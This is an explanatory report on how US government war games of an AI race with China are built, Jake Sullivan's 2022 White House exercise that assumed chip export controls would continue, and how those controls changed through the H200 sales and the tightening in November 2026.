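# US government war games of an AI race with China, and the scenarios they leave out

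## What a government war game is and what it is for

A war game is an exercise in which people make decisions in a made-up conflict or competition and face the consequences. The modern form comes from Prussia, where the army adopted it in 1824 under the name Kriegsspiel, and armed forces have used it ever since to train officers and try out plans. Civilians use it too. General Carsten Breuer, Germany's chief of defence, recalls in a foreword to the Bundeswehr's war-gaming handbook that he used the Prussian method to think through the next wave of infections while leading the federal crisis team in the coronavirus pandemic.

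In recent years officials and researchers have used war games to study artificial intelligence, particularly a race between the United States and China to build the most capable systems. The White House ran a classified exercise on that race in 2022. US defence games usually take place in secure rooms, according to *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Outsiders therefore know the method mainly from handbooks and from exercises published by research organisations.

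### How an exercise is built

A war game begins with a sponsor, the war-gamers' term for the person or office that has a problem and generally pays for the game. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* advises designers to do no further design work until the sponsor has a problem or a question. The sponsor and designers then agree on an aim, at most three or four objectives, and how the sponsor will use the results.

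*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of exercises at RAND, a US research organisation. Each takes two hours and the players need no preparation. The researchers wanted to know how the US government could prepare for a crisis caused by advanced AI. They asked which judgements officials would struggle to make, which capabilities they would wish they had, and which response plans should have been written beforehand.

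The scenario is the story that the players enter. This one opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. The designers set it 12 to 18 months ahead and told the players that anything the scenario did not mention was as it is today, including the general tenor of US politics. Some default like this is unavoidable because nobody can describe a whole world for a two-hour meeting, but it also carries existing policy into the future. A continuity assumption is the premise, stated or not, that one's own government's present policy stays in force throughout the scenario.

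Ten to 16 players then take roles. In the RAND exercise, each player represents a senior post and defends its interests, but does not imitate the person who holds it. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and runs the meeting. Larger games divide the players into a Blue team, which plays one's own side, and a Red team, which plays the adversary. A separate group, called control, sets the scenario, keeps play moving and judges outcomes.

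Between turns the organisers give players new information, which war-gamers call an inject, as a written message, a simulated telephone call or a video. In RAND's inject, a week has passed and players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control, which are now spreading through networks worldwide.

Somebody also has to decide what the players' choices lead to, which is called adjudication. An expert umpire can rule on the result, the players can argue until they agree on what would probably happen, or a table of rules or a computer model can determine the outcome. Most games mix these methods. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) warns that umpires can become a "dominant player", and that umpires who nudge results towards the average can hide how badly a plan would cope with bad luck.

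At the end of the game, RAND's facilitator asks the players to reassess their first-turn advice and, in some runs, to work backwards from the crisis to what might have prevented it. Notetakers record the discussion throughout the game. Analysts then compare the notes from several runs and write an after-action report, which gives the organisers' account of what happened and their conclusions. In US emergency planning, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) pairs this report with an improvement plan that lists corrective actions. A defence sponsor has no such obligation and, as GAO points out, uses the results at its own discretion.

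### One team, opposing teams, or no players at all

FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* distinguishes a tabletop exercise from a game roughly as most practitioners would. In a tabletop exercise, the participants are all on the same side and talk through a hypothetical emergency, with a script supplying the problems they face. In a game, two or more teams usually compete under rules and create problems for each other.

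RAND's exercise is a tabletop exercise. Its second turn follows a prepared story, regardless of what the players advised in the first. It hardly qualifies as a war game under a strict standard that the UK Ministry of Defence quotes, because a structured discussion has no opponent and the players' actions have no consequences over time. GAO, however, counts tabletop exercises as war games, and Smith and colleagues use both terms. The label matters less than what organisers can learn. They can learn from a one-team discussion what officials want, fear and do not know, but not how an adversary would respond, because nobody in the room is trying to win on the adversary's behalf.

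Intelligence Rising is a competitive game. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 runs of it between 2020 and 2024, in which teams played governments and technology companies racing towards radically transformative AI. A team that tries to slow a rival has to deal with the rival's response. The organisers have less control over this kind of game, because players who choose their own moves may never reach the problem that the sponsor cares about. Designers often constrain Red, the team playing the adversary, for this reason. NATO Allied Command Transformation treats the practice as normal, though every constraint removes some of the independence that makes Red useful.

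In scenario planning, analysts work out several different futures, without players, and decide what they would do in each. The futures have to be plausible but need not be likely. Herman Kahn pioneered the approach at RAND in the 1960s. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give Royal Dutch Shell as its most famous success, because the company used scenarios to come through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors. A war game usually follows one story in depth, so writing a second scenario is often a cheaper way to explore what happens if a basic premise fails than staging a second game. However, a written scenario has no live opponent looking for flaws in it.

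### Who takes part, and how the National Security Council fits in

An interagency exercise involves several departments of the US government, usually coordinated by the National Security Council staff in the White House. The Trump administration's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025) sets out the council's current structure. This presidential memorandum replaced one from February 2021, which was in effect in 2022.

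The president chairs the Council. Its members include the vice president, the secretaries of state, defence, the treasury and energy, and the attorney general. Committees below the Council do most of the preparation. Policy coordination committees, whose members are mostly assistant secretaries, develop options on particular subjects. The Deputies Committee, made up largely of the departments' second-ranking officials, checks that an issue is ready for decision and monitors what happens afterwards. The next level up is the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level meeting chaired by the national security adviser. It prepares recommendations for the president and settles by consensus issues that do not need the president's attention. If its voting members cannot agree, the issue goes to the full Council.

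The president may attend any of these meetings but is not a regular member of the Principals Committee. An exercise that simulates the committee, as RAND's does, therefore ends with advice to the president and does not cover what the president does with it.

The choice of participants matters more than usual in games about chips, because the Commerce Department administers most US export controls but the secretary of commerce is not on the Council's fixed list of members. The national security adviser can invite anyone whose work is relevant to the issue. Smith and colleagues invited people from Commerce, the Pentagon, the State Department, the Treasury and the intelligence agencies, and filled other seats with former officials and analysts from research organisations.

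How much the committees decide varies by president. Slattery, Pamuk and Landay (2026), in *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up*, reported for Reuters that the Council staff was so central to many foreign policy decisions under President Biden that some officials at State and the Pentagon complained. After January 2025 President Trump purged the staff, and most of those who remained had no part in key decisions. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, also took on the national security adviser's work. Curtis (2026) reported in *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor* that he formally received the title in September 2026. The chair of the Principals Committee therefore also heads one of the departments represented on it. Players in an exercise that faithfully copies the committee process may be practising a procedure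 that the sitting president seldom uses.

### What the exercises are for

Smith and colleagues chose a game because the problem was so poorly understood. When nobody knows which factors matter or how they connect, researchers can learn about the problem's structure from the players' arguments. They also expected US policy on advanced AI to develop in response to crises rather than ahead of them. If they are right, a game is a useful way to find out beforehand what the first emergency meeting would lack.

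Other exercises rehearse procedures, such as who convenes the meeting, who has the authority to act, and which plan applies. NATO's war-gamers distinguish these rehearsals from war games because participants in a rehearsal are supposed to follow the procedure, while players in a game may abandon it for something better. In practice, an interagency tabletop exercise often includes some of both.

A game can also teach. Officials may remember a decision they made under pressure, even an imaginary one, better than a briefing, and they find out how colleagues in other departments see the same problem. Bringing them together can be a large part of the game's value. A US Navy logistics game that GAO observed in May 2022 had more than 200 participants from over 40 organisations. But one participant's takeaway differs from another's, according to Becca Wasser, who headed the gaming lab at the Center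 for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and spoke to Gordon (*Pentagon needs to do better job of tracking wargames report finds*).

Finally, a sponsor can use a game to test a plan and its assumptions before carrying it out. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month British game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected 42 ships to carry the army across the Channel in seven days. In the game, only 22 ships were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days.

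A test of this kind is useful only if its sponsor is willing to accept an unwelcome result. The UK Ministry of Defence gives the example of FMC Corporation, an American maker of armoured vehicles, whose head wanted to merge with a division of General Dynamics. The company's own game pointed to a different partner. He had the team repeat it several times with changed assumptions, but the result was the same each time. When he finally asked why nobody had told him the merger was a dumb idea, an employee said it was because the idea had been his.

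### Why one run is not a forecast

Players make different choices even when they start from the same position, and many games add dice or other chance events. A single run can therefore show that something could happen with those players and that umpire, but not how likely it is. The UK Ministry of Defence warns against drawing false lessons from one run.

A few runs of a war game can establish little. If an outcome would occur in one run out of three, and the runs are independent, the chance of never seeing it in four runs is (2/3)⁴, or about 20 per cent. Smith and colleagues ran their scenario four times, with very different groups of players. Nine of the twelve players in the third run were junior analysts, while all eleven in the fourth were current or former officials. The researchers drew up lists of issues and needs from these sessions, and put off judging which policies were best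 until they had many more.

Serious users of war games run them in series and check the results by other means. Ambler, Nix and Reese (2026) report that the US Marine Corps held twenty major war games in two years to support a single redesign of its forces. They complain that the service still has no formal process for sequencing such games.

Running a game more times does not, however, show how likely its scenario is, because the organisers chose that scenario. If every run begins with a certain policy in force, all the results apply to a world in which that policy survives.

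### AGI, chips and export controls

In most games of an AI race, the players are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Smith and colleagues described the definition as contested in 2025. Some people require human level or better on every intellectual task, while others care more about whether the system could rapidly go on to superhuman levels. In a game, a player who uses the first definition may see a rival's AGI as a lead they can close in time, while a player who uses the second may see it as the last chance to act.

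Advanced chips matter because developers need enormous amounts of computation to build the most capable AI systems. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers as the model processes vast quantities of data. Most of this work consists of simple multiplications that can be done in parallel, so developers use specialised chips that do many at once and link thousands of them together in data centres. They also need chips to run the finished model for users. A developer with more and better chips can train larger models, try more ideas and run more copies of the result. Gruetzemacher and colleagues name these computing needs among the reasons so few actors have the power to steer AI. The chips are very hard to make, and only a few companies in a few countries can produce the best ones or the machines used to make them.

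Governments can exploit this through export controls, which forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require the seller to obtain a licence. The controls that matter here cover mainly advanced AI chips and chip-making machines. A rival without access to the best chips can use weaker ones in larger numbers, smuggle in the best ones, rent computing power in another country or build up its own industry. Each option takes money or time, and controls on the machines slow the last one further. In Intelligence Rising, disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI but did not stop it, and they made relations between the players less stable. That finding rests on the facilitators' memories of play under the game's own rules, so it is weak evidence about the size of any real delay. The real delay depends on how well the government enforces the control, how fast the rival finds substitutes and how long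 the control lasts.

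## The 2022 White House exercise

In 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, began a series of classified meetings at which officials worked through how a race with China for advanced AI might go. He has since said that the officials took US export controls on chips as given in their scenarios. The Trump administration later loosened those controls, including by allowing Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, to sell its powerful H200 to China. Public information about the meetings comes mainly from two interviews Sullivan gave after leaving office in January 2025.

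### What Sullivan has disclosed

In the first interview, published in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025), Sullivan said he had started an interagency scenario-planning process to prepare for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence met in the White House Situation Room. They tried to anticipate what the United States and China would each do, including by "playing them against each other to see how the race might unfold". Sullivan would not disclose how the exercises ended.

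Commerce, which would have to carry out any loosening of the chip controls, was therefore represented. TIME doesn't give the participants' names or ranks, so they may have been cabinet secretaries meeting as the Principals Committee or specialists several levels down. It is also unclear whether Biden attended.

Tina Nguyen asked Sullivan about the exercise in January 2026, in The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. Her introduction describes an exercise on every possible outcome of an AI arms race, "from trade wars to real wars", possibly including AGI, and on how the federal government would respond. Sullivan does not describe this range in his published answers, but the interview was edited, so Nguyen's wording may reflect something he told her.

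Nguyen asked Sullivan whether he had ever run a scenario in which the private sector's interests won out over the government's. Sullivan replied that his team had not considered that the United States might roll back its own export controls. He said they had worked with scenarios "presuming continuity of the export control policy", and that maybe this was "a failure of imagination on my part".

This does not quite answer the question, because companies can get much of what they want while the controls stay in place. After the first chip rules came out in October 2022, Nvidia designed two modified chips, the A800 and H800, that it could still legally sell to China, and sold them until the government tightened the rules a year later. Sullivan did not say whether the exercise had covered this kind of workaround. Nguyen's introduction also quotes the "failure of imagination" remark right after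 a passage on the profit motives of AI companies, which makes it sound as though Sullivan had overlooked those motives. In the transcript, he is making a narrower admission about the continuity of the controls.

The two outlets also disagree about what sort of exercise it was. TIME calls it scenario planning, while Nguyen calls it a planning exercise, a simulation and, in her question, a "war room simulation". The label affects how to read the omission. If the officials were doing scenario planning, a reversal of the controls is missing because nobody wrote one. In a war game with a free Blue team, the players could have lifted the controls themselves, perhaps in return for a Chinese concession, unless the organisers forbade it. Sullivan's word "presuming" suggests a fixed premise rather than an option that players considered and rejected. His phrase about playing the two countries against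 each other suggests moves and countermoves, but neither outlet mentions a separate Red team, an umpire or any rules, so the same officials may have argued both sides.

Sullivan has been more open about another set of exercises from the same year, which he described in *Jake Sullivan*, an interview with Jordan Schneider for the podcast ChinaTalk. In autumn 2022, US intelligence officials told Biden that if Russia's lines in Ukraine collapsed catastrophically, there was a 50 per cent chance that Putin would use tactical nuclear weapons. Sullivan and his colleagues ran tabletop exercises in the Situation Room on what would happen, how the United States would respond, and how Russia would react to that response. Officials at the AI meetings may also have talked through several rounds of action and reaction, though Sullivan has not said so.

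### How far to trust the account

Sullivan convened the meetings, so he should know who came and what the scenarios assumed. He also volunteered the point about continuity, which is a reason to believe it, since it does not reflect well on him. But he built the controls and is now a prominent critic of the decision to loosen them. It helps his argument if nobody in the Situation Room could imagine a rollback, because that makes the rollback look more abnormal. He was also speaking more than three years after the process began, about material that he may not discuss in detail.

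Neither outlet quotes another participant or a document. *Walling Off China* (2025), The Wire China's history of the chip controls, draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials from the Biden administration and both Trump administrations. It names the people who designed the controls, including Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan, who had written about chip policy at a Georgetown University think tank before joining the White House. The article does not mention the exercise. That is little reason to doubt Sullivan's description, because the reporters were asking about regulations and the exercise was secret, but it means the article contains no confirmation from the officials best placed to give it.

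His testimony is therefore good evidence that the meetings took place and that the scenarios did not include a rollback, but it provides no evidence of what the officials concluded or whether they changed any policy as a result.

### Before or after the chip rules

Neither interview gives the month of the exercise, which matters because the Biden administration announced its first sweeping controls on AI chips and chip-making machines on October 7, 2022. According to The Wire China, staff were told to start work on the machine controls as early as the presidential transition, and Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. In August officials privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence for its two best AI chips, the A100 and H100. Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make much of the essential machinery, agreed to follow the American lead only in January 2023.

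If the exercise took place after October, the planners assumed that a published policy would stay in force. If it took place in the spring, they may have assumed that the still-secret rules would be published as planned, that the allies would join or the rules would work without them, and that nobody would reverse them. A spring exercise could also have influenced how officials wrote the rules, while one held after October could only have explored their consequences.

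An early date is quite possible. Sullivan said in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) that his team was convinced before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 that AI would transform basically everything and that computing power was central to an advantage in it. The exercise may also have begun before the announcement and ended after it. TIME describes a process of several meetings that Sullivan "kicked off" in 2022, so 2022 is safest read as the year it began.

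Schneider asked Sullivan what he would have done if China had responded to the October rules by cutting off rare earths, metals needed to make magnets and many other products. Sullivan said officials had considered retaliation before imposing the controls, and had kept them narrow partly to avoid provoking it. He has not said whether they considered it in the AI exercise or separately. He also conceded that his administration knew the United States depended on Chinese rare earths and took steps to reduce the dependence, but made little progress.

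### Why Sullivan expected the controls to last

Sullivan's main reason was the record of the first Trump administration. In 2019 that administration put Huawei, the Chinese technology company, on a trade blacklist. In 2020 it extended US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology, which stopped Taiwan's largest chipmaker from supplying Huawei. It also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China. Sullivan saw his own rules as an extension of these measures, and told The Wire China that he expected Trump's officials to sustain the technology restrictions because "they started them".

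He was much less sure about the rest of Trump's China policy, which he called "deeply unpredictable" in the same interview. He said he had thought both a grand bargain with Beijing and an almost unlimited trade war were possible. His expectation that the chip controls would survive is hard to reconcile with the possibility of a grand bargain. China badly wanted the controls gone, so lifting them would have been an obvious concession for the United States to offer.

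Sullivan's statements at the time are better evidence of his expectations than his recollections a year later. Nguyen cites an interview in Bloomberg News' *Biden Aide* to show that Sullivan was confident his policies would survive. The interview took place on January 13, 2025, a week before Trump's inauguration, and dealt mainly with a rule issued that day, which capped sales of advanced AI chips to most of the world. Sullivan said he would be surprised if the new administration looked at the matter for 120 days and decided it did not need the rule at all. Asked about Trump cutting deals with chief executives, he said company leaders "by and large" accepted the need for trade restrictions, and that it would be "extremely hard" to knock the United States off course. He also said that how the new administration proceeded was "up to them".

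The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it had rescinded that rule. Sullivan's forecast therefore failed within about four months for the most disputed of the Biden chip rules, but not for the older restrictions aimed at China. Export Compliance Daily's *Biden's Nat'l Security Adviser to Trump* (2025) reported that in one of his last public appearances in office he urged the incoming administration to keep technology restrictions on China in place, so he may have had some doubts about the older restrictions too.

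Many others also expected continuity. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that there was a "pretty unified sense" that Trump would be stricter than Biden, especially on China. Republicans in Congress had been asking for more controls for years. If Sullivan had asked experts in 2022 how likely a Republican president was to roll back the controls, most would probably have said it was unlikely.

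This explains what Sullivan expected in 2025, but the exercise began in the first half of Biden's term, when nobody knew who would succeed him. Sullivan has not said whether the planners considered a change of president and judged the controls safe, or never raised the subject. The rules could also have been loosened under Biden. The Wire China reports that during the 2023 revision, the Commerce Department under Gina Raimondo proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to the A800, but the White House and three other agencies refused. Raimondo supported tightening the rules in other respects, so she was not campaigning for repeal. Still, within about a year of the first rules, a department represented in the Situation Room was arguing for a higher limit on chip performance, and planners could have built a plausible scenario on that disagreement alone.

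### The uncertainties he did plan for

Sullivan did take uncertainty seriously. On October 24, 2024, he presented Biden's national security memorandum on AI in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington, and said he had to make sure the government was "ready for every scenario along the spectrum". He meant the range of expert views on the pace of AI progress. Some experts thought that capabilities would keep growing exponentially, perhaps with dramatic results within the decade, while others expected a plateau, where the hard work would be putting existing systems to use. The spectrum did not include different US policies, and Sullivan mentioned the chip controls as something the government had already done.

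In the same speech he said planning was harder because private companies, not the government, were leading the development of AI. He thought the government was "fully capable" of managing the resulting tension between public and private interests. So he recognised the problem that Nguyen would raise just over a year later, but assumed the government would stay in control.

His working habits fit this picture. In a mid-2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he described his thinking as linear and concrete. He considered transformative AI within a couple of years "distinctly possible" but not inevitable, and made policy on that basis. To test a judgement, he told Schneider, he liked to have people with opposing views debate it until they had isolated where they disagreed. This method is good for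 examining a disputed forecast, such as when AGI will arrive, but less useful for testing a belief that everybody in the room shares, because nobody is there to argue the other side.

Sullivan came close to this point himself when he complained to Schneider that AI strategy rests on "hidden assumptions" that nobody has properly examined. His example was again the speed of AI progress. Later in the conversation he predicted bigger swings in US foreign policy and said that future national security advisers would have to contemplate "dramatic departures". Schneider asked whether he would have pushed harder or less hard on China if he had known what was coming. Sullivan called the question reasonable but "a bit of a mind-bender", and said he would have to think about it. It is therefore unclear how useful he would have found the missing scenario. A planner who expects a successor to lift the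 controls might impose them faster, try to get Congress to write them into law, or put less effort into them and more into domestic research.

Sullivan returned to scenarios in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay he wrote with Tal Feldman for Foreign Affairs. It was published on January 27, 2026, about three weeks after his interview with Nguyen. They ask whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or level off for a long while, whether rivals will find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier or concentrating on spreading and applying existing technology. The combinations of answers give eight possible worlds, and the task for policymakers is to decide what the United States should do in each. For example, if superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy, and China is racing, Washington would tighten export controls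 as far as it could enforce them.

Sullivan and Feldman thus treat American policy as a choice to make once the world is known, not as one of the uncertainties. This is natural in advice to a sitting government, which controls its own decisions at least until the next election. They note that Washington can make it harder or easier for China to catch up by tightening or loosening export controls. In their scheme, the government that the essay is meant to advise would itself push the world towards the one in which China catches up easily if it allowed the sale of H200 chips.

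## What happened to the chip controls after 2022

The continuity assumption held from October 2022 until December 2025. During that time, no US president let China buy a better chip than the Biden rules allowed. President Trump then approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in return for a 25 per cent cut for the US government. In November 2026 his administration moved back towards restriction. By then, Beijing had kept most of the approved chips out of the mainland.

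Throughout this period, exporters have needed a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to China. The H200 decision changed how officials judge applications, so it is better described as a partial rollback than an end to the controls.

### The Biden rules

In a speech in September 2022, Sullivan said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later, on October 7, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes export rules, issued its controls. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them and chip-making equipment, according to the rule that revised them a year later (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Exporters could apply for a licence to sell the chips to China, but the Bureau would refuse by default.

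The first rule applied only to chips that reached both of two limits. One was a score of 4,800 on a scale now called total processing performance, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number processed. The other was a rate of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. To avoid the rule, Nvidia made the A800, which kept the A100's processing speed but had slower links to other chips, at 400 gigabytes a second. It did the same with the H800, a version of the much faster H100.

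In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the test of link speed. A score of 4,800 was now enough to bring a chip under the controls, and lower limits applied to chips with high performance for their area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which stayed just below the new limits.

| Nvidia chip | Total processing performance (approximate) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Presumption of denial from 2022, case-by-case review since January 2026 |
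| A800 | 5,000, with slower links | Legal without a licence until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,800, with slower links | Legal without a licence until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Legal without a licence until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Presumption of denial until January 2026, case-by-case review since |
| B200 (Blackwell, the next generation) | 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

The policy that Sullivan's planners expected to continue was changing even under Biden. For the first year of the controls, Chinese companies could legally buy the H800, which is about as fast at arithmetic as the H200 but has less memory and slower connections to other chips. A scenario that assumed only that "export controls stay in place" would not have specified how much computing power China could buy.

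The last big Biden rule on chips was the AI diffusion rule, the worldwide cap on sales that Sullivan defended in January 2025. It let a small group of close allies buy chips freely. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg says the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted safety and security conditions. Exporters did not have to comply with most of it until May 15, so the new administration had four months to decide whether to keep it.

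The administration dropped the rule in May 2025 but left its text in the regulations until November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) then rescinded it and noted that the government had never enforced it. In the meantime, exporters had to work out which older rules still applied. In May 2026 the Bureau issued guidance reminding them that they needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, that requirement dates from November 2023.

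### From the H20 to the H200

Trump's first move on chips for China was stricter than Biden's policy, much as Sullivan had expected. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20, which in practice stopped the sales. In July it reversed itself and told Nvidia it would grant licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these chip sales to China. This first reversal only restored China's access to a chip it could have bought under Biden, but it established that companies could pay for permission.

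In September 2025 the Bureau extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. A second reversal came that autumn, after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the extension for a year.

Trump went further with the H200. On December 8, 2025, he announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved customers and that the government would take 25 per cent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15. Officials now review applications case by case for chips with a performance score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The new performance limit is more than four times the score of 4,800 that had triggered a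 presumption of denial since 2022.

The exporter has to certify that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them. It may send China no more than half as many units of a chip, such as Nvidia's H200, as it has shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer has to screen its customers and keep unauthorised users from renting the chips remotely.

The policy applies only to exports from the United States, but Nvidia's supplier makes the H200 in Taiwan. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips to America first, where an independent laboratory tests samples and the government collects its 25 per cent as an import tariff. The government probably chose this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

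The rule did not commit the government to approving any particular number. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (Phillips-Robins, 2025), notes that Commerce, State, Energy and Defense all have a say on licences. TIME lists the same four departments among those at the 2022 exercise. Phillips-Robins said sales to China might follow the pattern of Trump's deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025 Trump promised them millions of chips, but six months later the Commerce Department had approved only 35,000.

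### How many chips reached China

Phillips-Robins was right to expect few deliveries, but he thought Washington would do most of the slowing, and Beijing did it instead. By the time the January rule appeared, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people who spoke to The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

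In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. The first sizeable deliveries came that summer. *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Reuters, 2026) reported that TikTok's owner ByteDance and the internet company Tencent had received about 10,000 chips each. James (2026) wrote in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Washington had licensed perhaps 100,000 for each company, but that Beijing required them to keep most of these outside the mainland.

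The two governments' conditions were almost incompatible. The January rule lifted the presumption of denial only for users located in China or Macau, and kept it for Chinese companies' sites elsewhere. Beijing wanted most of the chips kept outside the mainland. Hong Kong counts as part of China under US export rules but lies outside the mainland, which may help explain why so many chips ended up there. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) put the number waiting in Hong Kong in early November at around 600,000.

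The Hong Kong estimate of 600,000 H200s is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, enough to buy 80,000 H200s at a plausible price of $30,000 each. If those sales had included all 600,000, each chip would have cost only $4,000. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the chips as sold, or the estimate may be too high. Either way, tens of thousands are known to have reached users on the mainland.

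On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. The January US rule allowing the sales remains in force.

### The turn back towards restriction

The November 2026 rule restricted a different route, renting chips. The controls had long covered chips that a Chinese company bought for its own data centre abroad, but the company could still rent time on chips owned by a Malaysian or Singaporean firm. Since November 19, exporters have needed a licence if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social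 media use.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Trump administration had abandoned the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement as too broad, but eighteen months later it brought back a narrower version for the countries that worried it most.

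This tightening may matter more to China than the H200 sales did. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the tightening could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The lower figure is more than four times what Nvidia would earn from China in a year at its autumn rate of licensed sales.

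Unusually, Commerce said that it had not written its own rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau's press release, attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) TIME's list of participants in the 2022 exercise does not include the Treasury.

Congress has meanwhile tried to limit the president's discretion over chip sales to China. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The most important, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *House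 defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that by December 8 the House text contained all three bills and Congress was on course to pass it within days. The ban would set a minimum restriction that a president could not remove with a new regulation, but it would not change the H200 policy.

### The case for selling

Supporters of the H200 sales argue that a ban helps Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which uses the revenue to fund its next design and learns from their complaints what to fix. If Nvidia sells them a better chip, Huawei loses that revenue and feedback. Chinese developers also keep writing for Nvidia's software, which makes it harder for them to switch later.

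Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for months for the chip sales to China, and in April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Chinese companies wanted the chips, and Alibaba and Tencent were reportedly pressing their government for access within days of Trump's announcement. Beijing resisted. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build up demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. If so, Chinese officials agree with the supporters that sales by Nvidia would hold back China's own industry, which is also some evidence for the argument.

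But the plan has not worked, because the same resistance meant Washington could not make Beijing let in enough of the chips to hurt Huawei. Phillips-Robins pointed out in December 2025 that China's drive for self-sufficiency began long before the chip controls, and that the Chinese government had already signalled it would make companies keep buying from Huawei and let foreign suppliers fill the gaps.

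### The case against

Opponents argue that computing power is China's main constraint in AI and that the United States should not relieve it. Sullivan told the New York Times that the decision was "nuts". Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, makes the case most fully in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*. He argues that China matches or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and lags only in chips. He notes that Premier Li Qiang and Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, have both publicly said that the shortage of chips limits China's progress.

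Such statements could partly be a plea for imports, but the production figures support them. Phillips-Robins cites public estimates that American firms would make at least twenty times as many AI chips as Chinese firms in 2025 and fifty times as many in 2026, adjusted for performance. Huawei did not expect to match the H200 until late 2027.

The H200's advantage depends on which chip it is compared with. McGuire calls it more than six times as powerful as the best American chip then available in China, which is correct if that chip is the H20. Phillips-Robins puts its lead over Huawei's best chip at about 30 per cent. A Chinese company that already used Huawei's chips would therefore gain much less from each H200 than the sixfold figure suggests, and would benefit mainly from being able to buy them in large numbers.

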